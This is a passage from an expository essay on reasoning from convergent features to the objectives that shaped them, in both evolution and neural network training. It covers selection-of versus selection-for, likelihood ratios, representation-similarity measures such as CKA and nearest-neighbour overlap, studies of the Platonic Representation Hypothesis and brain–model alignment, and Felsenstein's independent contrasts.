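# Inferring what a system was selected to optimise from features shared across systems

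## What the inference claims and the steps it takes

Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages independently evolve similar features. Biologists have long treated it as evidence about natural selection. If distantly related animals with the same way of life repeatedly evolve the same feature, selection probably favoured that feature, and the way of life probably explains why. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to brains and trained neural networks, hoping to infer from a shared feature what evolution or training selected for.

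The standard example is the body shape of fast swimmers. Sharks are fish, dolphins are mammals, and ichthyosaurs were marine reptiles that died out roughly 94 million years ago. Yet dolphins, the later ichthyosaurs and the fastest sharks all have a torpedo-shaped trunk, a narrow tail stem and a crescent tail fin. Motani and Shimada (2023), in *Skeletal convergence in thunniform sharks, ichthyosaurs, whales, and tunas*, add tunas to the group and find that the likeness extends to the backbone. In the animals of this build that they measured, the widest vertebra averaged 9.1% of the length of the tail stem, compared with 4.9% in other swimmers. But a shark's backbone bends up into the top lobe of its tail, while an ichthyosaur's bent down into the bottom one. Their ancestors also looked different. Dolphins, for example, descend from four-legged land mammals.

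Anyone who knows a little about how water flows will find the resemblance unsurprising. In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) consider the reverse inference, from shared features to the pressures that produced them. They imagine alien scientists from another universe who have simplified 3D models of Earth's animals and some of their evolutionary history, but who know nothing of our physics. Kulveit and Hadshar guess that the aliens could work out a decent amount of that physics from cases of convergence, along with a fair bit about Earth's environment. The thought experiment isolates the inference because the aliens know the outcomes but not the pressures. Kulveit and Hadshar are interested in what such reasoning might reveal about advanced AI. The aliens need the evolutionary history because without it they could not tell a shape that arose three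 times from one that arose once and spread.

### Terms

A *selection process* is any process that keeps or strengthens variants according to how well they do. Natural selection is one example, and training a neural network is another, with a qualification given below. A network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The *objective* is the quantity by which the process favours some variants over others. For animals it is reproductive success, while for a network it may be a training loss, which is a measure of error that training reduces, or the ratings that people give to its answers.

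A *feature* is any property that one can compare between systems, such as a crescent tail fin or a network's representation of apples (the pattern of internal activity that pictures of apples reliably produce in it).

A *convergent feature* is a similar feature that arose independently in two or more systems, whatever the cause. The torpedo body is the biological example. For neural networks, Quanta Magazine (2026) describes separately trained models that develop similar representations, and a few studies in which more powerful models resembled each other more than weaker ones did. The biologist Jonathan Losos (2011) points out in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint* that random change alone can leave species more alike than their ancestors were, so calling a feature convergent does not imply that selection produced it.

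A feature is *shared by descent* when several systems inherited or copied it from one source. Darwin's example was the framework of bones common to the human hand, the bat's wing, the porpoise's fin and the horse's leg. If two companies make chatbots by further training the same published model, the chatbots share features in much the same way. One animal can show both kinds of likeness. A dolphin's outline is convergent with a shark's, and the bones in its flipper match a bat's by descent.

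### Is gradient training selection?

In one sense, training a network is plainly not selection. *Natural Induction*, a 2024 paper on whether adaptation can arise without natural selection, describes natural selection as the differential survival and reproduction of randomly varying types. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, involves neither survival nor reproduction. It adjusts a single network. At each step the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The variants are slightly altered versions of the current network that nobody ever builds.

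The case for calling it selection anyway is mathematical. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both processes in one form:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of trait values (the population's averages in evolution, the single network's weights in training) and Δθ is its change in one step. The force f is how steeply performance rises with each trait, and the matrix M rescales it. The term b contains changes from other sources, such as the momentum that many training algorithms add, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, f comes from a regression of fitness on the traits, and M is the traits' covariance matrix, which shows how much each trait varies in the population and how much the traits vary together. Frank then lets the population shrink towards a single point. The regression slopes become gradients, other measures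 of curvature replace the covariances, and the equation becomes an update to one list of numbers.

Frank says explicitly that the law is a way of partitioning change, not an empirical hypothesis. It shows that both processes climb the slope of their objective, but not that they will arrive at the same features, since M, b and ξ can differ greatly between a population of fish and a neural network. In both processes, a feature can be present because of its effect on the objective, which is enough for the inference to begin, but it can also be present for another reason.

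### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober made that last point in 1984 with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games*, a paper on the image of natural selection as a filter, describes a toy with balls of various sizes and colours and four platforms with holes, the widest at the top and the narrowest at the bottom. Shaking it sends the smallest balls to the bottom. In Sober's own text, quoted on the blog Hodges' Model, balls of the same size also happen to have the same colour. The smallest are black and the next size up are pink, so the balls that collect at the bottom are black.

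According to Sober, the toy selects both the small balls and the black ones, but it selects *for* smallness only, because a ball gets through a hole because it is small and its colour has no effect. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines selection *of* a trait as occurring when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection *for* a trait as occurring when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. More generally, this report says that a process selects for a feature when it favours the feature because of the feature's own effect on the objective. A *by-product* is a feature that spreads because it is tied to a feature the process selects for.

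That 2008 paper is a reply to Jerry Fodor, who had argued that nothing in nature could make a claim about selection-for true. Fodor thought such a claim would need either a Mother Nature who chooses with a trait in mind or laws about which traits are fitter, and that neither exists. Sober answers that claims about selection-for are ordinary causal claims. For instance, biologists have excellent evidence that farm pests were selected for resistance to DDT. He also notes that Fodor concedes the point for the toy, where the structure of the machine determines which property matters.

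This seems right, but nobody could establish it by examining only the sorted balls, because in that batch every small ball is black and every black ball at the bottom is small. One has to look at the holes, or drop in a large black ball and see whether it gets stuck. A survey of shared features has the same limitation as examining the sorted balls. It shows selection-of directly, but the inference needs to establish selection-for.

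Frank's equation shows the same thing in symbols. Take a looser version of the toy in which size and colour usually go together but not always. Leaving out b and ξ, the change in average colour in one round is

Δ(colour) = Cov(size, colour) × f(size) + Var(colour) × f(colour)

where Cov is the covariance of the two traits, Var is the variance, and each f is the slope of success on one trait with the other held fixed. Set f(colour) to zero, so that colour has no effect at all. Average colour still shifts, for as long as size matters and colour goes along with it. When the two coincide perfectly, as in Sober's toy, no regression can separate the slopes in the first place.

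Plain gradient descent can change one feature of a network as a side effect of improving another, because the features people care about, such as representations and habits of behaviour, each depend on very many weights and share some of them. This can happen even though gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its own slope and leaves a weight with zero slope where it is.

### The inference as a ratio

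How strongly, then, does a shared feature support the claim that there was selection for it? Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, work with a principle called the law of likelihood. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures by how much. Their topic is common ancestry, but the same tool fits selection:

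LR = P(O | S) / P(O | N)

- P(O | S) is the probability of O supposing that S is true, and P(O | N) likewise for N.
- O is the observation that two systems, A and B, both have the feature X.
- S is the hypothesis that there was selection for X in the history of both.
- N is the hypothesis that in at least one of them there was not.
- LR is the likelihood ratio. Above 1, the observation favours S. Below 1 it favours N, and at exactly 1 it is worthless.

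The numerator is usually less than 1 because a feature that selection favours may never arise. The right variants may not appear, or another solution may arise first.

Most of the trouble is at the bottom, because N is a bundle of different stories. A and B may have inherited X from one source. Chance may have produced it twice. There may be a *constraint*, a limit or bias in which variants can arise at all: Losos mentions salamanders, many species of which have independently gone from five toes to four because a limb bud with fewer cells makes fewer toes. Or X may be a by-product. Numbering these stories N₁, N₂ and so on,

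P(O | N) = P(O | N₁) P(N₁ | N) + P(O | N₂) P(N₂ | N) + …

where P(N₁ | N) is how plausible the first story is, supposing that N is true. A single rival that is both plausible and likely to produce X will keep the ratio low, however absurd the others are. When Losos asks what other than natural selection could have given sharks, tunas, ichthyosaurs and dolphins their shape, he is in effect asking the reader to agree that every term in this sum is small.

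A high ratio does not by itself make S probable. It must be multiplied by the prior odds on S, P(S)/P(N), so a hypothesis that was very improbable to begin with can remain improbable even when the ratio favours it. Applying the formula numerically also requires a count of independent origins.

The root of all this is a remark in the *Origin of Species* (1859), where Darwin calls adaptive resemblances "almost valueless to the systematist", because distant lines of descent can adapt to similar conditions and come to look alike. Sober (2010), in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin*, puts the torpedo shape beside the human tailbone. Humans share the tailbone with monkeys and have no use for it, which makes it good evidence of kinship. Selection could be expected to give large aquatic predators the torpedo shape whether or not they were related, which makes it poor evidence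 of kinship and, for the same reason, promising evidence about selection. (The rule has exceptions. Sober and Steel point to the genetic code, which is useful to everything that has it and is still strong evidence of common ancestry.)

### The steps, and what each guards against

Written out in full, the inference from a shared feature to an objective makes five claims, each of which needs its own support.

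1. The systems really share the feature. The mistake here is to take a likeness in the description, or in a score, for a likeness in the systems. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) reports on researchers who raised this doubt about the similarity scores behind the neural-network example above.
2. The feature arose independently in each. Otherwise one origin passes for many. Kulveit and Hadshar's example is hooves, which are common but which, on their account, all go back to one ancestor. That hooves are widespread shows that they do no great harm, and not much more.
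3. There was selection for the feature. This is the guard against chance, constraint and black balls.
4. The selection was under this objective and not some other. The mistake is to read the objective off whatever the feature happens to be good for now.
5. The objective is informative about what the system pursues today, or about systems nobody has examined yet. The mistake is to assume that either follows automatically.

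Darwin identified an instance of the fourth mistake in the inference that skull sutures evolved to ease birth. Sutures are flexible seams that help a young mammal's head through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have them too. As Sober reconstructs the reasoning, the common ancestor most likely had sutures before live birth evolved, so easing birth cannot be why sutures evolved.

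Even in the textbook case, this step is less settled than it looks. Kulveit and Hadshar give the usual account, that sharks and dolphins needed speed and energy efficiency. Gutarra, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of body plan evolution on the hydrodynamic drag and energy requirements*, tested the energy part by simulating water flow around digital models of a bottlenose dolphin and nine ichthyosaurs, from early lizard-shaped species to late fish-shaped ones. The early shapes produced about 1.4 times as much drag per unit of volume as the later ones when all the models had the same length, but the difference vanished when they had the same volume. Gutarra and colleagues consider volume the fairer basis, since it stands in for body mass, and they conclude that the torpedo shape did not reduce the energy needed for steady swimming. They found that doubling an animal's length did cut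 drag per unit of volume, by about 55%, and that switching from eel-like to tail-driven swimming could cut the energy needed by up to half, going by the efficiency of living animals. Gutarra, Stubbs and colleagues (2022), in *Large size in aquatic tetrapods compensates for high drag*, extended the comparison to plesiosaurs, which had long paddles and often very long necks, and found no significant difference in drag from ichthyosaurs and whales once they accounted for body size.

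These models are rigid bodies moving at constant speed, so they leave out bursts and turns. The benefit of tail-driven swimming fits well with the joints and stiffened backbones that Motani and Shimada describe. Selection may have favoured the tail, with the deep trunk as a by-product, or the trunk may have helped in some way that does not show up in steady swimming. One can therefore be quite confident that selection shaped these bodies and still be unsure which part it favoured, and for what.

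The fifth step concerns what a system itself pursues after selection. This is its *learned goal*, and it can differ from the objective that shaped the system. A dolphin, for example, pursues fish, not low drag or reproductive success. Carrying the result over to new systems is a separate problem. Adrian Currie's *Convergence as Evidence* (2013) analyses this as taking a trait and its associated environment from one lineage and projecting the pair onto another. The projection fails when the new lineage lacks something the original had. Kulveit and Hadshar observe that the shark's shape depends on having a backbone; squid also hunt in open water but look nothing like sharks. A convergent feature that depends on an earlier condition in this way shows *contingency*, and neural networks show it too. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, discusses image classifiers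 that agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples but report a toaster after a barely visible change to the pixels. Classifiers that had to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them also made sense to people. For example, an elephant had to be turned green and given spikes before it was classified as a dinosaur.

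## Deciding whether two systems share a feature

Two systems can match under one description and differ under another, so deciding whether they share a feature starts with choosing a description. Labrids, the family of fishes that includes the wrasses, have jaws of many builds, yet Losos reports that quite different jaws can produce the same suction force. We would therefore conclude that these fishes had converged if we measured suction, but not if we compared their bones.

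### Structure and function

A fish that feeds by suction expands its mouth cavity, which lowers the pressure inside and pulls in water and prey. The strength of the pull depends on several traits. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Mechanically Complex Systems* lists, among others, the width of the gape, the length of the mouth cavity, the cross-section of the muscle that powers the movement and that muscle's leverage. A thicker muscle can therefore make up for poorer leverage. Biologists call this *many-to-one mapping*, which Parnell, Hulsey and Streelman (2012), in *The Genetic Basis of a Complex Functional System*, describe as several structural configurations producing one function.

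Some of this freedom is plain geometry. When a cichlid, a member of another large family of fishes, pushes out its jaws, four parts of its skull move as a four-bar linkage, which is a closed loop of four rigid links joined by hinges. Lowering the lower jaw turns the maxilla, a bone of the upper jaw. *Trophic divergence of Lake Kivu cichlid fishes* gives the usual measure of how well the linkage passes on the motion:

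KT = rotation of the maxilla / rotation of the lower jaw

KT stands for kinematic transmission. For a given starting angle and movement of the lower jaw, it depends on the lengths of the four links. Enlarging all four by the same factor leaves KT unchanged, so only three proportions matter. KT is a single ratio and can't determine all three, so many differently shaped jaws transmit motion equally well.

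As a result, selection on suction need not produce a matching change in the bones. In sunfishes, according to *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Mechanically Complex Systems*, the rate at which the skull changed shape is only weakly associated with the rate at which suction performance changed. Losos describes a similar case in plant-eating lizards, which have converged in how much force the jaw transmits as it closes, but not on one jaw shape.

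Systems can also share a structure without sharing its function. Losos writes that some salamanders with webbed feet can cling to smooth, wet surfaces, but many cannot. He also mentions the tree-like form, which has evolved many times. Some prehistoric trees related to today's clubmosses lacked tissues that living trees rely on, and would have had trouble staying up for long. They probably grew tall only late in life, to reproduce. Animals can also share a working mechanism but use it differently. Camarillo, Burress and Muñoz (2024), in *Four-bar Geometry is Shared among Ecologically Divergent Fish Species*, found that the geometry of jaw linkages in wrasses and cichlids changed only a little when the fish shifted to harder or more evasive prey.

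Losos favours describing features by function, because selection acts on a trait through what it enables an animal to do. The biologist Arnold Kluge had objected that nobody has a standard of similarity independent of language, so grouping the Arctic fox's white fur with the ptarmigan's white feathers is only a choice of words. Losos replies that performance is such a standard. Researchers can measure how well the fur and the feathers hide each animal against snow, and can check that birds and bats both fly.

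This answers Kluge, but it requires someone to choose which performance to measure, and that choice already involves a guess about the objective. People test wings for flight because they suspect that flight mattered. If the guess is wrong, they may miss a real convergence in some other function.

Whether two systems count as sharing a feature also depends on which other systems they are compared with. Lizard heads mostly resemble those of other lizards in the same family, whatever the animals eat. But plant-eaters from different families have become more alike than one would expect from comparing their meat-eating relatives. Losos counts this as incomplete convergence, which a survey would miss if it recorded only whether two heads look the same.

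### Comparing internal representations

In neural networks, many different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. A layer of 1,000 units can be arranged in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 ways, so matching two networks weight by weight is hopeless.

At the other extreme, one could compare only outputs. This covers only the inputs somebody happened to try. Some classifiers, for example, agree with people about apples until an attacker alters the pixels. As with the labrids' jaws, systems can also behave alike while differing internally. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues in which networks agreed functionally although their internal representations did not align.

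Most researchers therefore work at a level in between. They show both systems the same n inputs, say 1,000 photographs, and record how every unit responds to each one. In a brain, a unit may be a small block of tissue that a scanner can distinguish. This gives each system a table with one row per photograph and one column per unit. Row 17 is the same photograph in both tables, but the columns have no natural correspondence. Researchers commonly compare the tables in four ways.

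*Representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience, measures how different the two rows are for every pair of photographs in each system. This gives two lists of n(n − 1)/2 differences, and the score is the correlation between them. The score does not depend on which unit does what or on overall scale. If one correlates ranks instead of raw values, it is also unaffected by any stretching that keeps the differences in the same order.

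*Linear prediction* looks for weighted sums of one system's unit responses that reproduce the other system's responses. One fits the weights on some of the photographs and tests them on the rest. Neuroscientists often use this to score trained networks as models of a brain area. Because the weights can be as large as the fit requires, the method counts a signal in the first system as present however faint it is, as long as it can be amplified. The score also depends on which system is used to predict the other, since A may predict B well even when B predicts A badly.

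*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, starts from a table K whose entry for photographs i and j says how similar their rows are in the first system, and a table L that does the same for the second. Centring removes the average level from both. Then

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Apart from a constant that cancels, HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) multiplies the centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products. CKA therefore works like a correlation between two tables of similarities, with 1 for a perfect match. Linear CKA measures the similarity of two rows as the sum of the products of their entries. Rotations and uniform changes of scale don't affect it, but stretching a single direction can change it, and large differences between inputs dominate it.

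*Nearest-neighbour overlap* throws away the most. For each photograph, one finds the k others that the first system represents most similarly, does the same in the second system, and counts how many appear in both sets. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, write the average as

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

where Nᴬ(i) is the set of k nearest neighbours of input i in system A. All distances can change without affecting this score, as long as the neighbours remain the same.

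Six pictures are enough to make the measures disagree. Suppose that each system has only one unit, which responds as follows:

| | cat | dog | horse | car | van | boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| System B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

With one unit per system, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the rows, which here is 0.97. The systems look almost identical by this measure because both put animals at one end and vehicles at the other. But the nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 0, because every picture has a different nearest neighbour in each system. The cat's, for example, is the dog in A and the horse in B. With k = 2, the overlap is 1, because each animal's two nearest neighbours are the other two animals in both systems, and the same is true of the vehicles.

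The disagreement can go the other way. Suppose A places pictures of a cat and a dog at 0 and 1, a car and a van at 10 and 11, and a rose and a tulip at 20 and 21, and B swaps the vehicles with the flowers. Every picture keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap at k = 1 is perfect, but CKA is only 0.25. Neither measure is always stricter than the other, and whether two representations are similar depends on the respect in which they are compared.

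### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These choices have decided much of the argument over the best-known claim of convergence between networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that deep networks represent data in increasingly similar ways, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. They proposed that the networks are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's ideal forms. They then reasoned from the shared feature to its cause, discussing several selective pressures that might push networks towards that model.

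Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. A vision model processed each picture, a language model processed its caption, and the score was the nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10 at whichever pair of layers matched best. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher against vision models, but the scores were low. Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with one vision model and one language model and got 0.135, compared with about 0.01 for chance.

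In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of the apparent trend comes from the similarity measures themselves. The first problem is width, the number of units in a layer. When a layer has many units and the test has few inputs, even noise makes each input look similar to itself and to nothing else. Two unrelated networks then produce similarity tables with the same pattern, high on the diagonal and low elsewhere, which raises their CKA score. For independent noise with n inputs and d units in each network, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d), or about 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs. The units of real networks are correlated, which lowers the score. Gröger and colleagues compared models with up to eight times as many units as inputs. Larger models tend to be wider, so their scores rise whether or not they have more in common.

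Depth also inflates similarity scores. If researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Depth inflates nearest-neighbour overlap too, but width hardly affects it, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of the number of units.

To correct both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing, so that each picture goes with some other picture's caption, and rerun the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show what scores unrelated representations would get. The threshold τ is a value that such scores exceed at most 5% of the time, and the raw score s becomes

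calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, shrinks to 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two representations remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues say that the convergence in the global measures "largely disappears", which is fair for the calibrated scores themselves, though a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. In their view, the models still share similar patterns of which inputs are close to which, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This weakens Huh and colleagues' argument only a little, since they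 had found only a weak trend with CKA and relied mainly on nearest-neighbour comparisons.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours depends on the size of the collection. With only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest make up about 1% of the collection and may not be very close, so two models can pick the same ones because nothing better is available. With millions more, the models may make sensible but different choices. The vision model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. In the tests, overlap between vision and language models among the ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million, while overlap between two vision models or two language models held steady. Overlap between vision and language models also held steady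 if k grew with the collection, so that the neighbourhood always covered 1% of it.

The toy example showed the same effect on a small scale, with agreement at k = 2 hiding complete disagreement at k = 1. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. They add that the agreement Gröger and colleagues call local is actually coarse. This seems right, given how few pictures that test used.

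You and colleagues challenge the local reading from another side. CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways: it takes in the whole collection, and it depends on distances. To separate the two, they join all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length and count the links that two models have in common. In the example with the flowers, three of the five links match. This measure covers the whole collection but ignores distances, and with it the trend towards greater similarity in more capable models survives calibration. The trend flattens once they also require the distances to match, which they do by giving each shared link the weight

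w = exp(−|log Dᴬ − log Dᴮ| / τ)

Here Dᴬ and Dᴮ are the rescaled lengths of the link in the two models, and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but below 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. The stricter settings therefore require nearly identical lengths, so it is unsurprising that separately trained models did not pass. The useful result is that models agree on relations across the whole collection, not only within small neighbourhoods.

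Whether similarity still rises with capability is a separate question, and a more interesting one for the inference, because a likeness that grows as networks get better at their task looks more like a result of the objective. Koepke and colleagues found that the rise levels off for recent language models on the original Wikipedia data. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this levelling off to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between similarity to a vision model and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clean content seems to matter more than length. But accuracy on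 a test of school mathematics did not correlate significantly with similarity. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so these results all concern coarse agreement.

The comparisons include networks with random weights. On well-captioned pictures, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models had overlap scores a little above 0.3, while pairs that worked on the same kind of data reached about 0.5. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, scored lower than the separately trained vision and language pairs. This is a good reason not to read the score as a measure of how well a model connects words and pictures.

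Larger language models tend to match vision models better, but size is not the only thing that raises the score. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.184 with vision models for a text model with 109 million parameters (weights), compared with 0.154 for the best ordinary language model it tested, which had 72 billion. The small model was trained on text accompanying 940 million images on the web. This suggests a more mundane explanation for part of the convergence: people tend to write about what pictures show, and a model trained on enough of that writing learns the same groupings.

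All these scores describe how a network encodes its inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines how the encoding affects outputs. It compares how small changes to internal activity alter each model's outputs, fits a rotation from one model's directions of change to the other's, and tests whether the rotated directions have causal effects in both models. It reports approximate agreement between language and vision models. This method is closer to the suction test than to the comparison of bones, and a direction with causal effects in both models is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the score.

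### Brain scans and 630 models

The same methods can compare a network with a brain. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports that vision models that are more similar to one another also tend to be more similar to human brain activity and to perform better on new data. In the largest study of this kind, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), Shen, Zhao and colleagues describe their results as a form of convergent evolution. They presented a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026.

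Shen and colleagues compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from four people. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each person had looked at thousands of photographs in the scanner. The vision models received the same photographs, and the language models received captions of them. They then calculated CKA between the models' layers and each of 180 regions of the cortex. A model's overall score was the average CKA between the layer three-quarters of the way through the model and the nine best-matching regions (5% of the total).

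Better models had higher scores. The correlation with performance was 0.89 for the language models, on combined reasoning and knowledge tests, and 0.53 for the vision models, on recognising objects in photographs. The conference poster, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, adds that the correlations fall to 0.54 and 0.31 after controlling for model size, but still concludes that brain similarity tracks capability and not the number of parameters. Size seems to account for a good part of the original relationship, and capability seems to matter even after controlling for it. The score averages only the best-matching few of 180 regions, so we also need to know how high those would score by chance, as Gröger and colleagues asked about layers. Because everyone in the scanner was looking at pictures, the high figure for language models concerns the visual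 meaning of captions, a limit that the ICML abstract of *Alignment between Brains and AI* acknowledges.

Shen and colleagues tracked when brain similarity emerged during training in two model families, Pythia (language) and MixNet (vision). In Pythia, similarity began to rise after about 1% of training and had levelled off by about 10%, before scores on two language tests reached half their final level. In MixNet, similarity had reached about 85% of its maximum a fifth of the way through training, while accuracy climbed more gradually. Shen and colleagues suggest in their 2025 preprint that, given this timing, brain-like representations may be a "necessary stepping stone" to higher capability.

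The ICML version more carefully calls brain similarity an early-emerging correlate of learning. It supports this with Granger tests, which check whether adding the past values of one series improves predictions of a second series over using the second's own past alone. Past similarity helped predict later performance in nine of ten cases, and past performance helped predict later similarity in three.

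Even if similarity to the brain reliably rises before skill does, this does not show that training selected for that similarity. A falling barometer precedes a storm and helps to predict it because the same change in the air causes both. Training could likewise cause both the similarity and the skill. Early on, a network learns coarse regularities in its data, such as which things tend to occur together, and these are presumably in human brains as well. Harder skills take longer to learn. The similarity curve would then lead the skill curve and pass a Granger test, even if the particular ways in which the network resembles a brain contribute nothing to those skills.

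The tests also make performance appear to improve later than it does. One of the two language tests offers a choice between two answers, so a model that knows nothing gets half of them right by guessing, and a model can improve for a long time before its score changes much. But gradient descent lowers the error in predicting the next word, not the error on this test, and the prediction error starts to fall almost immediately. Prediction error is therefore the curve to compare with brain similarity when asking what the model was selected for.

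Gradient descent responds only to the current slope of the loss, so the gains that a representation makes possible after 10% of training cannot explain why it appeared after 1%. It must have lowered the loss at the time or come along with something that did. Similarly, skull sutures ease birth in mammals but existed before live birth evolved. A feature can be indispensable to a later development without having been selected for that use. In the preprint, similarity in the middle layers of the Pythia models rose early in training and then declined somewhat, which is weak evidence that training does not steadily favour it.

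An intervention is more informative than an ordering in time. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) compared language models that they had made less brain-like with well-matched models that remained brain-like, and found that the less brain-like models did substantially worse on language tasks. This is evidence that either brain similarity itself or some other property damaged by the extra training is useful. The result also poses a problem for the view that the original training selected for brain-likeness, because that training rewarded predicting text, a skill that Merlin and Toneva aimed to keep intact. If a model can lose much of its similarity to the brain and still predict text about as well, the original objective provided little selection pressure for that similarity, however much it helps with other tasks.

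## Counting independent origins

If ten systems share a feature, how strongly this supports selection depends on how many times the feature arose independently, which could be ten times or only once. Hooves, for instance, count only once if all hoofed animals inherited them from one ancestor. Keeping an inherited feature is still some evidence of selection. Fish that move into dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, so fish in sunlit water presumably keep theirs because they use them. But a lineage can also keep a feature because nothing removes it.

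Anthropologists call this difficulty *Galton's problem*. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a survey of some 350 societies to the Anthropological Institute, showing which customs of marriage and descent tended to go together. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the societies had arrived at their customs independently, since some might have copied them from a common source. Independent cases are harder to count among societies than among hoofed animals, because societies borrow customs from their neighbours as well as inheriting them from their ancestors, and a family tree does not show borrowing.

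Where features pass between species only by inheritance, biologists can count origins on the species' family tree. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, describe the simplest method, which is to work out which ancestors had the feature and count the separate transitions to it. The count depends on how easily lineages lose the feature. Suppose that, of four species, A and B are each other's closest relatives, as are C and D, and only A and C have the feature. It may have arisen separately in A and C, or once in the common ancestor of all four and then disappeared in B and D. If losing the feature is much easier than gaining it, a single origin is the better explanation.

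The tree can also bias the count. One method of building a tree picks the one that requires the fewest changes in the animals' traits. Speed and Arbuckle point out that this method minimises convergence by design, so anyone who then counts convergences on the tree will probably find too few. Trees built from other evidence, such as DNA, largely avoid this bias. As an example of how severe the problem can be, the biologist David Wake wrote that salamanders had no generally accepted tree because every proposed one required extensive convergence and reversal.

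### Independent contrasts

Many traits vary by degree, so there are no separate origins to count. Biologists then ask whether two traits change together, and related species can inflate the evidence for this too. To avoid this, Joseph Felsenstein proposed in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) to compare the changes that occurred after lineages split instead of the species themselves.

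Here are four imaginary swimmers, with speed and tail stiffness in arbitrary units:

| Species | Speed | Tail stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 9 |

If we treat species A, B, C and D as four independent observations, the correlation between speed and tail stiffness is 0.97 and statistically significant (p = 0.03). But suppose that A and B split 1 million years ago, as did C and D, and that the lineages leading to the two pairs split 8.5 million years ago. Within each pair, the faster species has the less stiff tail. The whole correlation therefore comes from one difference between the pairs, which may have arisen in a single ancestor.

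Felsenstein's method starts with the closest relatives. Subtracting B from A gives −1 for speed and +1 for stiffness, and subtracting D from C gives the same. The method assumes that traits drift like a random walk, so the variance of a difference is proportional to the time the two lineages have spent apart. Each pair has had 2 million years of separate evolution (1 million in each species), so we divide each difference by √2.

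Next, we estimate each ancestor's traits by averaging those of its two descendants. This gives 1.5 on both traits for the ancestor of A and B, and 9.5 on both for the ancestor of C and D. These two lineages evolved separately for 7.5 million years before they branched again. Because the averages are estimates, the method lengthens each branch by (1 × 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 million years, to 8 million each and 16 million in total. Dividing the difference of −8 on each trait by the square root of this total gives −8/√16 = −2.

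| Contrast | Speed | Tail stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| C minus D | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| Ancestor of A and B minus ancestor of C and D | −2 | −2 |

The direction of subtraction is arbitrary, so we measure the correlation around zero instead of around the averages:

r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²) = (−0.5 − 0.5 + 4) / 5 = 0.6

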